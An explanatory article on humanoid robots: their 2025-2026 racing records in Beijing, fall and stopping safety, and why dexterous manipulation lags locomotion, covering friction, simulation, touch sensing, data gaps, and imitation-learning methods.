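Chinese companies hold the speed records. Unitree is China's best-known maker of humanoids. Its shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in August 2026, valuing the company at about $50 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese robot Tiangong Ultra beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (2026). Honor, a smartphone maker, builds a running robot called Lightning. X-Humanoid, also known as the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, builds the Tiangong robots.

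Most of the results come from two events in Beijing. Humanoids ran a half-marathon there in April 2025 and again in April 2026, and the second World Humanoid Robot Games drew 2,056 robots to an indoor speed-skating arena in August 2026. The table gives the best robot results from each year. The Games results come from Global Times (2026), the half-marathon times from an Associated Press report, KIOS's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026), and the human track records from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026).

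| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | about 57 min |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | no comparable event |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | no comparable event |

In 2026, Tiangong Ultra won all three track races and Lightning won the half-marathon. Robots ran every distance at least twice as fast as the year before.

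Reports disagree on the best 100-metre time of 2025. Global Times (2026) gives it as "over 12 seconds" in its report on the 100-metre final, but Khaleej Times, IT之家's *38.15秒跑完400米，天工队夺得本届人形机器人运动会首金* (2026) and Global Times's own closing report all give 21.50 seconds. The slower time also fits the 400 metres that year. According to 刘 (2026), in *人形机器人超越人类男子400米世界纪录*, a Unitree H1 won that race in 1:28.03, which averages 22 seconds per 100 metres.

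The closing report also gives 4:11.44 as the winning time in the 4 × 100-metre relay. That time almost certainly belongs to the 400-metre obstacle race. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, had already given it for that race, and so does 紫牛新闻's *娇羞跑姿”机器人再夺金！拿下400米障碍赛冠军* (2026). A relay team with that time would have run more than six times slower than a single robot over the same distance.

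Live Science gives the best standing high jump as 2.88 metres, while Global Times describes a team raising the record to 3.40 metres on the fourth day. The lower figure may come from an earlier round. Live Science also warns against comparing the robots' jumps with the human record of 2.45 metres, because human high jumpers take a run-up. But a run-up helps the humans, so a robot that clears more than 2.45 metres from a standstill has done something harder, if the organisers measure height in the same way.

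### Were they running by themselves?

Only about 40 percent of the robots in the 2026 half-marathon ran autonomously, according to Mint (2026), while people steered the rest by remote control. The winning robot, a Lightning, was autonomous. A remote-controlled Lightning finished two minutes earlier, in 48:19, but lost because the scoring rules favoured autonomy.

The rules were stricter at the Games in August. Robots had to run every track race except the two obstacle races without human control, according to 北京青年报's *天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026). But in a flat race, an autonomous robot doesn't have much to decide beyond how to stay in its lane and keep going.

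The 400-metre obstacle race was closer to conditions outside a stadium, with 16 obstacles that included a seesaw, swinging tyres, a row of narrow posts, a high platform and a net to crawl under. People controlled all the robots in the final remotely, according to 央视新闻's *从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026). The winner was a Tiangong Omni, a smaller sister model of the Ultra. A day earlier, a robot of the same model had won its class in the flat 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. The winning obstacle run took five and a half times as long, even with a person deciding where the robot went.

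### What the records measure

These performances are superhuman, but a 100-metre race is a very narrow task. The surface is flat, the route is known, and only the time counts, so engineers can design the whole machine for speed.

For the half-marathon, Honor's Lightning was 169 centimetres tall with 95-centimetre legs. Honor's engineers say they modelled its proportions on those of outstanding athletes. A person of that height measures about 90 centimetres from the hip joint to the floor, so the robot's legs were only slightly long. Before the Games, the engineers lengthened them by 10 centimetres. Longer legs cover more ground with each stride, which makes the robot faster if its motors can swing them quickly enough.

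Tiangong Ultra is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 52 kilograms, while the slightly shorter Atlas that sorted roof racks weighed 90 kilograms. A sprinting robot doesn't need arms that can lift a car wheel, and less weight lets it accelerate faster. X-Humanoid also fitted stronger and faster joint motors, improved the cooling, reduced air resistance and trained the robot specifically to accelerate, according to 世界新聞網's *百米競速8.64秒奪冠 天工機器人再破紀錄*.

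Scott Walter, a robotics analyst quoted by Live Science, credits the records mostly to "mechanical optimization to perform a single task extremely well". He is probably right about the jump from 2025 to 2026, given the long list of new parts, but this explains less of the improvement during the Games. Tiangong Ultra's best time fell from 9.39 seconds on the first day to 8.86 on the fourth and 8.64 on the fifth. Engineers are unlikely to have rebuilt the robot's legs that week, so changes to its software or to how it used its motors probably account for much of the improvement. The robot may also have been running closer to its limit in the final.

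Tiangong Ultra ran about as fast over 1,500 metres as over 400. It averaged 10.5 metres per second over 400 metres and 10.6 over 1,500, while the human record holders averaged 9.3 and 7.3. People slow down over longer distances because their muscles tire. Motors don't tire in this way, although they do get hot.

Heat also shaped the way Tiangong Omni ran. The robot became famous at the Games for sprinting with its hands in front of its face. Its engineers had planned an ordinary human arm swing, but reinforcement learning in simulation led to the other posture. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), Han Gang, an engineer at X-Humanoid, explains that swinging the arms fast puts a heavy load on the shoulder motors, which then heat up and use so much energy that the robot can't keep up its speed for 400 metres. Over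 a half-marathon, he adds, the hip joints overheat instead. Honor gave Lightning liquid cooling for the half-marathon.

### After the finish line

Many of the robots could not stop. The one that ran 9.39 seconds lost its balance right after the line and crashed into the padded wall, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) reports that after the final the robots collapsed one after another and helpers carried some off on stretchers. In the half-marathon, one robot fell at the start, another hit a barrier, and a third ran into a board beyond the finish.

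The pendulum model shows why stopping is hard. A robot with hips 0.95 metres high that runs at 11.6 metres per second, Tiangong Ultra's average speed in the final, has its capture point about 3.6 metres ahead. No leg can reach that far, so the robot needs many steps to slow down. Even on a surface with very good grip, it needs at least 8 or 9 metres to stop. The clock also stops at the finish line, so a team with only a few months to train its robot gains nothing by teaching it to brake well.

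A fall is a minor setback in sport. Guo Yijie, who leads development of the Tiangong robots, told Zhang and Chen that falls are normal in competition and that the robots' training includes getting up quickly. Robots in the fighting contest got back on their feet with broken arms and legs, though some then failed to find their opponents and wandered out of the arena.

These results show that two-legged robots can be agile enough to run. At the DARPA final in 2015, a humanoid that walked to the end of the course without falling was remarkable. But the running results provide almost no information about how often a robot falls in ordinary use. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society told Zhang and Chen that running 100 metres in under ten seconds doesn't mean a robot can work reliably in a factory for eight hours.

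### Stairs, doors and batteries

IT之家 reports that Tiangong Ultra can handle stairs, grass, gravel and sand, which may well be true. In March 2026, neither Kuindersma nor Hurst would promise that his company's humanoid could handle every staircase or doorway, but both were talking about reliability across buildings not prepared for the robot, so their caution is compatible with the report.

A working robot has to be very reliable because it takes so many steps. Suppose a humanoid climbs 20 flights of 15 steps during a shift, and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. If errors are independent, it climbs all 300 steps without a mistake on only 74 percent of shifts. To fall on no more than one shift in a hundred, it must make no more than about one error in 30,000 steps. Robots with either error rate would almost always reach the top of a single staircase, so a demonstration on one can't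 show which robot is more reliable.

Batteries are a smaller obstacle, at least in a factory. Boston Dynamics says Atlas runs for about four hours and can then change its own batteries in less than three minutes. Even at three minutes per change, the robot would lose little more than 1 percent of its working time, plus the walk to the charging station. Its limbs can also be replaced on site in under five minutes. The four-hour limit would matter far more in a search of a collapsed building, where the robot would have no charging station.

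Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told CBS News that software can advance at "super speeds" but that building reliable machines takes time. Wires that bend at every step eventually break, for example, which is one reason Atlas no longer has any across its rotating joints.

### When a robot falls near people

The 90-kilogram Atlas also fell over in front of the CBS reporters while attempting a duck walk, a walk in a deep squat. Kuindersma said that his team loves such moments because they often reveal something new about the system. That attitude is reasonable in a laboratory, but a robot of that weight could injure somebody badly if it fell on them. Its fall from a standing position releases nearly 800 joules, compared with about 600 for a 70-kilogram robot. The much lighter Tiangong Ultra carries about 3,500 joules of kinetic energy at full sprint.

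Boston Dynamics has tried to make Atlas safe enough to work without a fence around it. The robot detects people and pauses when one comes within a certain distance, and it has padding and few places where fingers could get caught. These measures work well to keep the robot's arm from hitting a passer-by, but less well against falls. A factory arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once somebody cuts the power. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance even while it stands still, so it can pause safely only while its motors, sensors and software are working. If one of them fails, or if somebody presses an emergency stop that cuts the power, the robot may fall on a nearby person.

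Keeping people further away than the robot's own height would solve this, but would give up much of the advantage of fitting into human workplaces. The problem is smaller for four-legged robots. Spot weighs about 33 kilograms and carries its body roughly half a metre above the ground, so it releases only about 160 joules if its legs give way. It can also stop and lie down when something goes wrong, which helps explain why customers were already using it for routine work while Atlas was still in training.

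## Why are hands harder than legs?

A leg mostly pushes on the ground, which is large, stays still and usually doesn't bend, while a hand pushes on the object it has to move, which may slip, turn, bend or break. This difference largely explains why robots learned to run before they could reliably pick up a glass.

### Contact and friction

Two touching surfaces can stick together, slide along each other or separate. Engineers call these contact modes, and each has its own equations. If a fingertip sticks to a cup, the two move together. If the fingertip slides, friction opposes the sliding with a force that depends on how hard the finger presses. Once the fingertip and cup separate, the force between them is zero.

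In the standard model of friction, a contact sticks as long as

sideways force ≤ μ × pressing force

The coefficient of friction, μ, depends on the two surfaces. *Non-prehensile Planar Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization with Complementarity Constraints* (2021) states the same limit geometrically, requiring the total force to stay inside a "friction cone" around the direction that points straight into the surface. If μ is 0.5, the force can lean up to 27 degrees from that direction before the finger slips.

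When two fingers hold a 300-gram glass from opposite sides, friction at each finger has to support half the weight, about 1.5 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, each must press with more than 7. Pouring 300 grams of water into the glass doubles both figures. A robot that always squeezed hard would crush a paper cup.

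A robot's weight presses its foot onto the floor, so the foot doesn't have to squeeze anything. In the pendulum model, the leg pushes along its own length, so if the hips are 0.9 metres high and 0.3 metres ahead of the foot, μ must be at least 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, whatever the robot weighs. Shorter steps need less friction, so one cautious way of walking works on many surfaces, but no single grip force suits both a wet glass and a paper cup.

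Hands also have more contacts to coordinate. If each contact has three possible modes, two feet have 9 combinations (3²) and five fingertips have 243 (3⁵). Over a four-stage task, that gives 6,561 possible sequences for the feet and about 3.5 billion for the fingertips.

These counts are rough. They are too high for a rigid object because all its points move together, so its contacts can't slide independently (*Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis*, 2018). *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) puts the usual number for one object at 50 to 400, few enough for a program to list. But the counts also treat sliding as a single mode, although a contact can slide left or right in a two-dimensional problem and in a continuous range of directions in three dimensions (*Dynamic On-Palm Manipulation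 via Controlled Sliding*, 2024).

The purpose of a hand's contacts adds more difficulty than their number. A walking robot's feet touch and leave the ground in a regular rhythm, and a sliding foot is an error. With their hands, people often slide things deliberately. A person may drag a coin to the edge of a table to pick it up, or let a key turn between finger and thumb to use it. A robot doing the same has to decide when each contact should stick and when it should slide.

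### How much error a task forgives

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, observe that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. That tolerance applies to the robot's route, and each footstep must be more accurate. In the pendulum model, an error of 5 centimetres decided whether the robot stopped. But a walking robot can correct a poor step with the next one, while a hand that knocks over a glass may not get another try.

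Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, sets the limit much lower. He writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Such accuracy is hard to achieve at the end of an arm. If the hand is 70 centimetres from the shoulder, an error of a tenth of a degree in the shoulder joint moves the hand 1.2 millimetres, and any error in the camera's estimate of where the glass is can add to this.

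The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guessed in 2025 from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel but not to put a key in a lock. People touch the lock with the tip of the key, feel where it catches and slide it in. Touch lets them succeed with less accurate aim, so a robot that can't feel has to see and move more precisely than a person.

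### What simulators get wrong

Simulated practice worked for legs because engineers can compute how rigid limbs move and measure how the motors behave. Hands also have to handle soft objects, which are harder to simulate. A rigid cup has six degrees of freedom, but a towel simulated as a grid of 50 by 50 points has 7,500, and engineers still have to find out how stiff the real towel is.

The 2020 survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes a robot that Matas and colleagues trained in simulation to handle objects that change shape. The simulator could not properly reproduce how much the objects gave way, and the physical robot failed to grasp the stiffer ones.

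Rigid objects are also hard to simulate. Goldberg attributes this to changing contacts between edges and surfaces, very small deformations, and friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. Simulated motion can look realistic and still be physically wrong.

*One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) traced such failures more precisely by training policies in simulation to open a box and then testing them on a physical robot. Two adapted versions of earlier methods did much worse on the robot than in simulation, because the fingers touched the wrong place or pressed with the wrong force. One placed its fingers correctly on the lid but pressed too weakly. The paper's own method rewards good contact, and its performance dropped less. It coped with changes in the box's material, weight and size, but got worse when a curved lip on the lid changed the shape the fingers had to push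 against. Several variants of the method scored almost perfectly in simulation but performed differently on the robot, so the simulated scores could not show which would work best.

Varying friction and mass during simulated training made walking policies robust to simulator errors. This variation helps hands less when the simulated objects require different actions, as a wet glass and a paper cup do. The policy then needs some way to detect which object the hand is holding.

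### One reward for walking, many for handling

An engineer can describe most walking tasks with small changes to a single reward. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) identifies this as a basic difference between walking and manipulation.

The reward for a single manipulation task need not be complicated. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations* (2019) mentions a reward with five terms for stacking Lego blocks and one with three terms for opening a door, while the humanoid walking reward described earlier has seven. But the walking reward works for every direction and many kinds of ground, whereas engineers have to design a new reward for each manipulation task. Folding a shirt is also much harder to score than forward speed.

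The 2025 study offers a partial solution. It splits each task into "contact goals", which specify where the hands should touch the object, and "object goals", which specify where the object should end up. With rewards based on these goals, a robot learned to pass an object from one hand to the other without demonstrations.

The variety of objects is a separate problem. *Sumo* (2026) argues that engineers can design a good range of simulated terrain for walking but can't easily simulate everything a robot might have to handle, which is why most successful manipulation has relied on human demonstrations. In *Sumo*'s own system, a policy trained in advance controls the legs, and a program searches during the task for ways to move the object, much as the older Atlas controller searched for its next movements.

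### Fingers and fingertips

Each of the four fingers of a human hand bends at three joints and swings sideways at the knuckle, which gives it four degrees of freedom. The thumb adds four or five more, for a total of 20 or 21 without the wrist, compared with one for a gripper with two parallel fingers.

Robot hands with many joints exist, but making them strong and durable is harder than building them. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a research model from a British company, has 24 joints including the wrist, and its motors control 20 degrees of freedom. According to Brooks, no one has built jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work, and the two-finger gripper is still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk alone sells more than 1,000 types of two-finger gripper.

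Hands are harder than legs partly because a finger, at about 2 centimetres wide, has no room for the large motor that fits in a robot's hip. Most of the muscles that bend human fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. Some robot hands copy this arrangement with cables, which add friction and wear out.

The difference in touch is larger. Brooks cites a 1979 count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes the nerve endings in the skin, which respond to different things:

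| Nerve ending | Responds to |
|---|---|
| Merkel cell complex | Gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture |
| Meissner corpuscle | Faint vibrations when an object begins to slip |
| Pacinian corpuscle | Vibrations deeper in the skin |
| Ruffini ending | Stretching of the skin |

Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling. Meissner corpuscles detect when the wet glass starts to slip, so a person can tighten their grip without knowing μ in advance.

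The best artificial fingertips already have more sensing points than human ones. Many contain a small camera that records from the inside how a soft pad deforms. Meta says that Digit 360, a research sensor it announced in 2024, has more than 8 million sensing points. But neighbouring points record nearly the same thing, and a hand also needs to feel all over and survive years of work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that touch technology is "way worse, more expensive, delicate and far behind cameras".

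### Brooks's case against learning from video

In September 2025 Brooks argued that humanoids trained mainly on video would not become dexterous. He was criticizing two American humanoid makers, Figure and Tesla, which had announced that they would train their robots on videos of people doing manual tasks.

Supporters of this approach point out that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, a technique from telephone engineering. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, an idea from studies of cat and monkey brains. Language models receive text already divided into tokens. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store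 it and play it back, so the video leaves out what the hand felt.

His evidence that touch matters includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way, and takes about four times as long.

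Brooks also doubts that robots should be learning a policy, which only reacts to what the robot senses. He thinks people follow a plan for the task and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, so he has a financial interest in this view.

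The match experiment shows that touch helps a person who learned with it. One reader objected under the essay that this doesn't mean a machine that never had touch must fail. The woman did eventually light the match. Brooks answered that other sensors might work and that he was ruling out only ordinary cameras. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what manual work requires, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise an object and pull it out without looking.

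A third reader drew a comparison with language models, which became fluent from text alone, although sceptics had long said that a machine could not master language without experiencing the things words refer to. The comparison shows that data that seem essential may turn out to be unnecessary. But language models needed far more data than anyone has for physical tasks.

### Can cameras replace touch?

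As a direct test, Holson published fifteen household challenges for humanoids in September 2025, including opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. He chose tasks that he thought would require touch or better hands, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot policies, completed eleven of them within about three months, using robots with simple grippers and no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras could do. He works with Brooks, who had used Holson's criticisms as evidence.

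The robots have cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When a gripper squeezes something, its rubber pads and often the object itself deform, and the policy can estimate the force from the amount of deformation, as with a spring scale. In the peanut butter task, the camera records the knife bending and the bread flattening. If a pad compresses by 1 millimetre under 5 newtons, a camera that can detect a fifth of a millimetre of movement can detect a change of 1 newton. Some touch sensors work in much the same way, with a camera behind a soft pad, so vision and touch are less distinct than the dispute suggests.

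These results weaken Brooks's claim that robots can't learn delicate tasks without touch data, but they don't test all of it. Brooks mainly criticized learning from video of people, whereas these policies learned from recordings of teleoperated robots, which include the robot's own movements. A wrist camera also can't see inside a pocket, so reaching into one may still require touch. Rivière and Denain put the policies' average reliability on these tasks at only about 52 percent and found no evidence that the key policy worked on locks it had not trained on. Holson warns that another table, other lighting or a different sock might make a policy fail.

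Others are trying to supply the missing data. Two weeks after Brooks's essay, Figure announced a new humanoid with fingertip sensors that the company said could detect a weight of three grams. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The wearer moves the robot hand along with their own and feels resistance at the joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. Daniela Rus, also at MIT, has volunteers cook while sensors record their movements, their gaze and the pressure at their fingertips, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. These recordings capture only part of what a hand feels, but they show that touch data is missing partly because companies chose to rely on video, which they considered sufficient.

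### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's argument is about the amount of data. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything that developers use to train a large model. His editorial counts text and images, while in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he describes the figure as reading time for text alone. The order of magnitude is plausible either way, since LeCun's estimate of 170,000 years of reading at eight hours a day equals about 57,000 years without a break.

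The largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. An operator who works for eight hours produces eight hours of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he considers it extremely difficult to recover exact 3D finger movements from flat images. He accepts that simulated data works for running and backflips, but not for dexterity.

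The figure is best read as a ratio, because many robots can collect data at once. Companies have already reported much larger collections. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a data company, gathered more than 100,000 hours of data in one year. According to *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, Generalist AI trained the base model of its GEN-1 system, released in April 2026, on about 500,000 hours of data from people wearing recording devices. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of data from robots that sort packages.

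| Collection | Length | 100,000 years is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperation dataset known to Goldberg | about 1 year | 100,000 |
| Scale AI, one year's work | 11 years | 9,000 |
| Ambi Robotics, package sorting | 22 years | 4,500 |
| Generalist AI, people with wearable devices | 57 years | 1,800 |

These collections are not interchangeable. Twenty-two years of sorting packages contain little about laundry, and the wearable devices recorded human hands instead of grippers.

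It's also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg expects them to need more, because physical work is more complex. But children learn to handle many objects by the age of four, after LeCun's 16,000 waking hours, so the amount required depends on the learner. Robot developers also start from models trained on text and images, which contain general knowledge about teapots and water, so they need robot data mainly to teach movement. GEN-1 reportedly needed only one hour of robot data for each new task.

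Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are fully general. Engineers would combine learning with traditional methods based on geometry and physics to make a robot useful at one task, sell it, and use the data from its work to teach it related tasks. Ambi's robots still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. This approach suits Goldberg's business, but it also produces data from real physical contact.

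*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* calculates how a company could close the gap faster. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, and it assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens per second. One robot would need more than 6,000 years of continuous work, which the essay raises to 70,000 to allow for time without useful data. Using 1,000 robots would cut this to 70 years, and the essay assumes that adding simulation and human video would each cut it by another factor of ten, to 0.7 years. The author expects the project to cost about a billion dollars.

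Dividing by the number of robots is reasonable if they do varied work. The two factors of ten are much less certain, because they depend on simulation and video each supplying something the other lacks. Both sources are weakest on the forces between a hand and an object, which the author concedes may be the hard part. If neither source helped, 1,000 robots would need 70 years and 10,000 would need seven.

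## How do robots learn to use their hands, and how well do they do it?

Most robots that can fold a shirt learned by imitation. An operator remotely controls two robot arms to fold one shirt after another, and developers then train a policy on the recordings. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, mentions hundreds to thousands of demonstrations for one task. Harder tasks need more demonstrations, and robots still fail at them more often. According to Rivière and Denain, Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations for an easy version of lacing a shoe and 3,000 for a messier version, and its robot succeeded 70 percent of the time on the first and 40 percent on the second.

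### Copying the operator

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to output whatever the operator did in the same situation. Suppose the recordings contain N moments. At moment i, the robot's cameras and joint sensors gave the observation oᵢ, and the operator commanded the action aᵢ. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to minimise the average squared difference between the policy's action and the operator's:

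(1/N) × Σ |π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ|²

This method needs no reward or simulator, which is a great advantage with cloth. But the formula doesn't measure whether the shirt ends up folded. A 1-centimetre error counts the same when the arm is crossing the table, where it does no harm, as when the gripper is closing on the collar, where it may cause the gripper to miss the cloth.

Small errors also lead to larger ones. If the gripper grabs a sleeve 2 centimetres from the usual place, the sleeve hangs differently, and the camera images show the shirt in a position slightly unlike any in the training data. The policy's next action is therefore less accurate, which leaves the shirt in an even less familiar position. LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumes that errors are independent, but here one error makes the next more likely.

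Suppose a robot folds a shirt in 30 seconds at ten actions a second, and each of the 300 actions has a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong. If the policy always recovers immediately, it makes 0.3 wrong actions per shirt on average. If it never recovers from its first error, about 41 of the 300 actions are wrong on average. For a small error rate ε and T actions, these averages are roughly εT and εT²/2, so without recovery, a task twice as long has about four times as many wrong actions.

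Real policies fall between these extremes, and they recover from mistakes better if their training data include examples of recovery. When Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal to walk, a teacher policy supplied the right action for every state the student policy reached. But when a robot learning to handle a crumpled shirt makes a mistake, a person usually has to take over and demonstrate the correction.

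### Several actions at a time

Many policies output a short sequence of actions instead of one. The policy that the Toyota team tested predicts 16 actions at a time. The robot carries out the first eight, at ten per second, and the policy then predicts another 16 from new camera images. The 30-second fold takes 38 predictions instead of 300, which gives the robot fewer chances to drift away from the training data.

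Choosing actions in sequences also helps with pauses. Operators often hold still before a difficult grasp, so the recordings contain many moments when the right action seems to be doing nothing. A policy that chooses one action at a time can get stuck at such a moment because the next camera image looks the same as the last. A sequence can include both the pause and the movement after it.

But the Toyota robot moves for 0.8 seconds without using new images, and a shirt can slip in that time. Large networks also need time to compute the next sequence. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a method that keeps a robot fast and precise despite this delay.

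### From random noise to a movement

Behaviour cloning has another problem when operators do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them start with a shirt's left sleeve and half with the right, and each sleeve is 20 centimetres from the shirt's centre. The average of the two positions gives the smallest average squared error, so the gripper goes to the middle of the chest and misses both sleeves.

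Diffusion models, which also generate images, avoid this by producing one plausible sequence of actions instead of an average. During training, a program adds random noise to a recorded sequence, and the network learns to predict the noise. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes some of it in each of K steps:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α(Aᵏ − γ × ε_θ(O, Aᵏ, k))

Here Aᵏ is the sequence with k noise-removal steps left, O is the robot's observations, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The numbers α and γ set the size of each step. After the last step, the robot carries out the result, A⁰.

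Flow matching reaches the same goal more directly. The training program draws random noise z, takes a recorded sequence a, and picks a time t between 0 and 1. It mixes z and a into x = (1 − t)z + ta and trains the network to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the recording. To act, the policy starts at random noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 1.

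At first the network's best prediction still points to the middle of the chest, because either sleeve could be the target. But a point slightly to the right of centre is more likely to belong to a recording of the right sleeve, so the predictions increasingly point that way and the gripper ends up there. If the noise starts on the left, the gripper goes to the left sleeve, so the random start determines which sleeve it reaches, which averaging could not do.

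### One model for many tasks

A policy trained only to fold shirts can't fold a towel, and it may fail if somebody changes the table. Developers therefore increasingly start with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and outputs robot motions. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee identifies RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, as the turning point. To make RT-2, Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to generate robot actions directly.

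Developers teach the network how to move by adding recordings from many tasks and robots. Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million recorded runs from numerous laboratories, covering 22 types of robot. Cloth behaves the same way whichever robot lifts it, but the same command moves two different arms differently, so the network has to learn how each body responds.

Physical Intelligence tested this kind of transfer with a model that *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a generalist with "emergent capabilities". It combines a language model of 4 billion parameters with a network of 860 million that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller, hobby-grade arms, MoveTheNeedle.news'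 *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports. It had practised other tasks on the industrial arms. This is stronger evidence of transfer than folding a new shirt with the smaller arms would have been, because the model had to find different movements for a skill it had seen only on other hardware.

Other developers start with a network that generates video. Such a network must already represent something about how objects move in order to predict the next frames. The company mimic robotics, which has tested such a model with the carmaker Audi, says the model can learn some tasks from 30 minutes of robot data, compared with 30 hours or more for earlier methods.

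### Practice on the robot

A policy that imitates operators also copies their speed, and people work more slowly when controlling a robot than with their own hands. Reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, and a person or a program records whether it succeeded. In one common method, a second network learns to estimate the chance of success from the camera images. Training then makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that raised this estimate and less likely to repeat those that lowered it.

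This practice trains the policy on situations its own errors lead to, which the demonstrations often leave out. It works best after imitation, because an untrained policy would almost never fold a shirt by accident and earn a reward. It is slow, because somebody has to crumple the shirt again after each attempt.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train π*0.6, a model that learns from its own attempts. The company says the model can double a robot's output (The Robot Report, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*, 2025).

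### Does broad training help?

The Toyota study is the best test of whether practice at many tasks makes the next one easier to learn. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) calls it the most rigorous evaluation on real robots to date. The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of the team's own tasks, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one task at a time. For comparison, the team trained a separate policy from scratch on each task's demonstrations.

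The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, and Rivière and Denain count another 47,000 in simulation. The team tested each policy 50 times on the real robots for each task and condition. For every starting arrangement, the evaluators ran all the policies in random order without knowing which one was running. They used a see-through photograph on the screen to put the objects back in the same places. Some trials changed conditions such as the objects or the robot station.

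The table shows for how many tasks the fine-tuned model had a clearly higher success rate, meaning that the difference was statistically significant.

| Tasks | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, real robot | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New and simple, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex, real robot | 2 of 5 | not tested |
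| New and complex, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Broad training helped, mostly when something had changed. On most of the other tasks, the two policies performed too similarly to tell which was better. Under each condition, the policy trained from scratch was clearly better at one simulated task. The last figure in the table is low partly because both policies rarely succeeded, which makes a difference between them hard to detect.

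Pretraining's saving in data was more impressive. In a real-world task, setting a breakfast table, the policy trained from scratch never finished. The pretrained model got further with 15 percent of the demonstrations than that policy did with all of them. On the complex simulated tasks, the pretrained model needed less than 30 percent of the data to match a policy trained from scratch.

Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained model did no better overall than the single-task policies, and it did worse on real robots in normal conditions. The team discovered after the tests that it had made an error in scaling the training data, which may be partly to blame. The success rates also can't show how good robots are in general, because the team deliberately chose tasks hard enough for policies to fail about half the time.

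### The Robot Olympics

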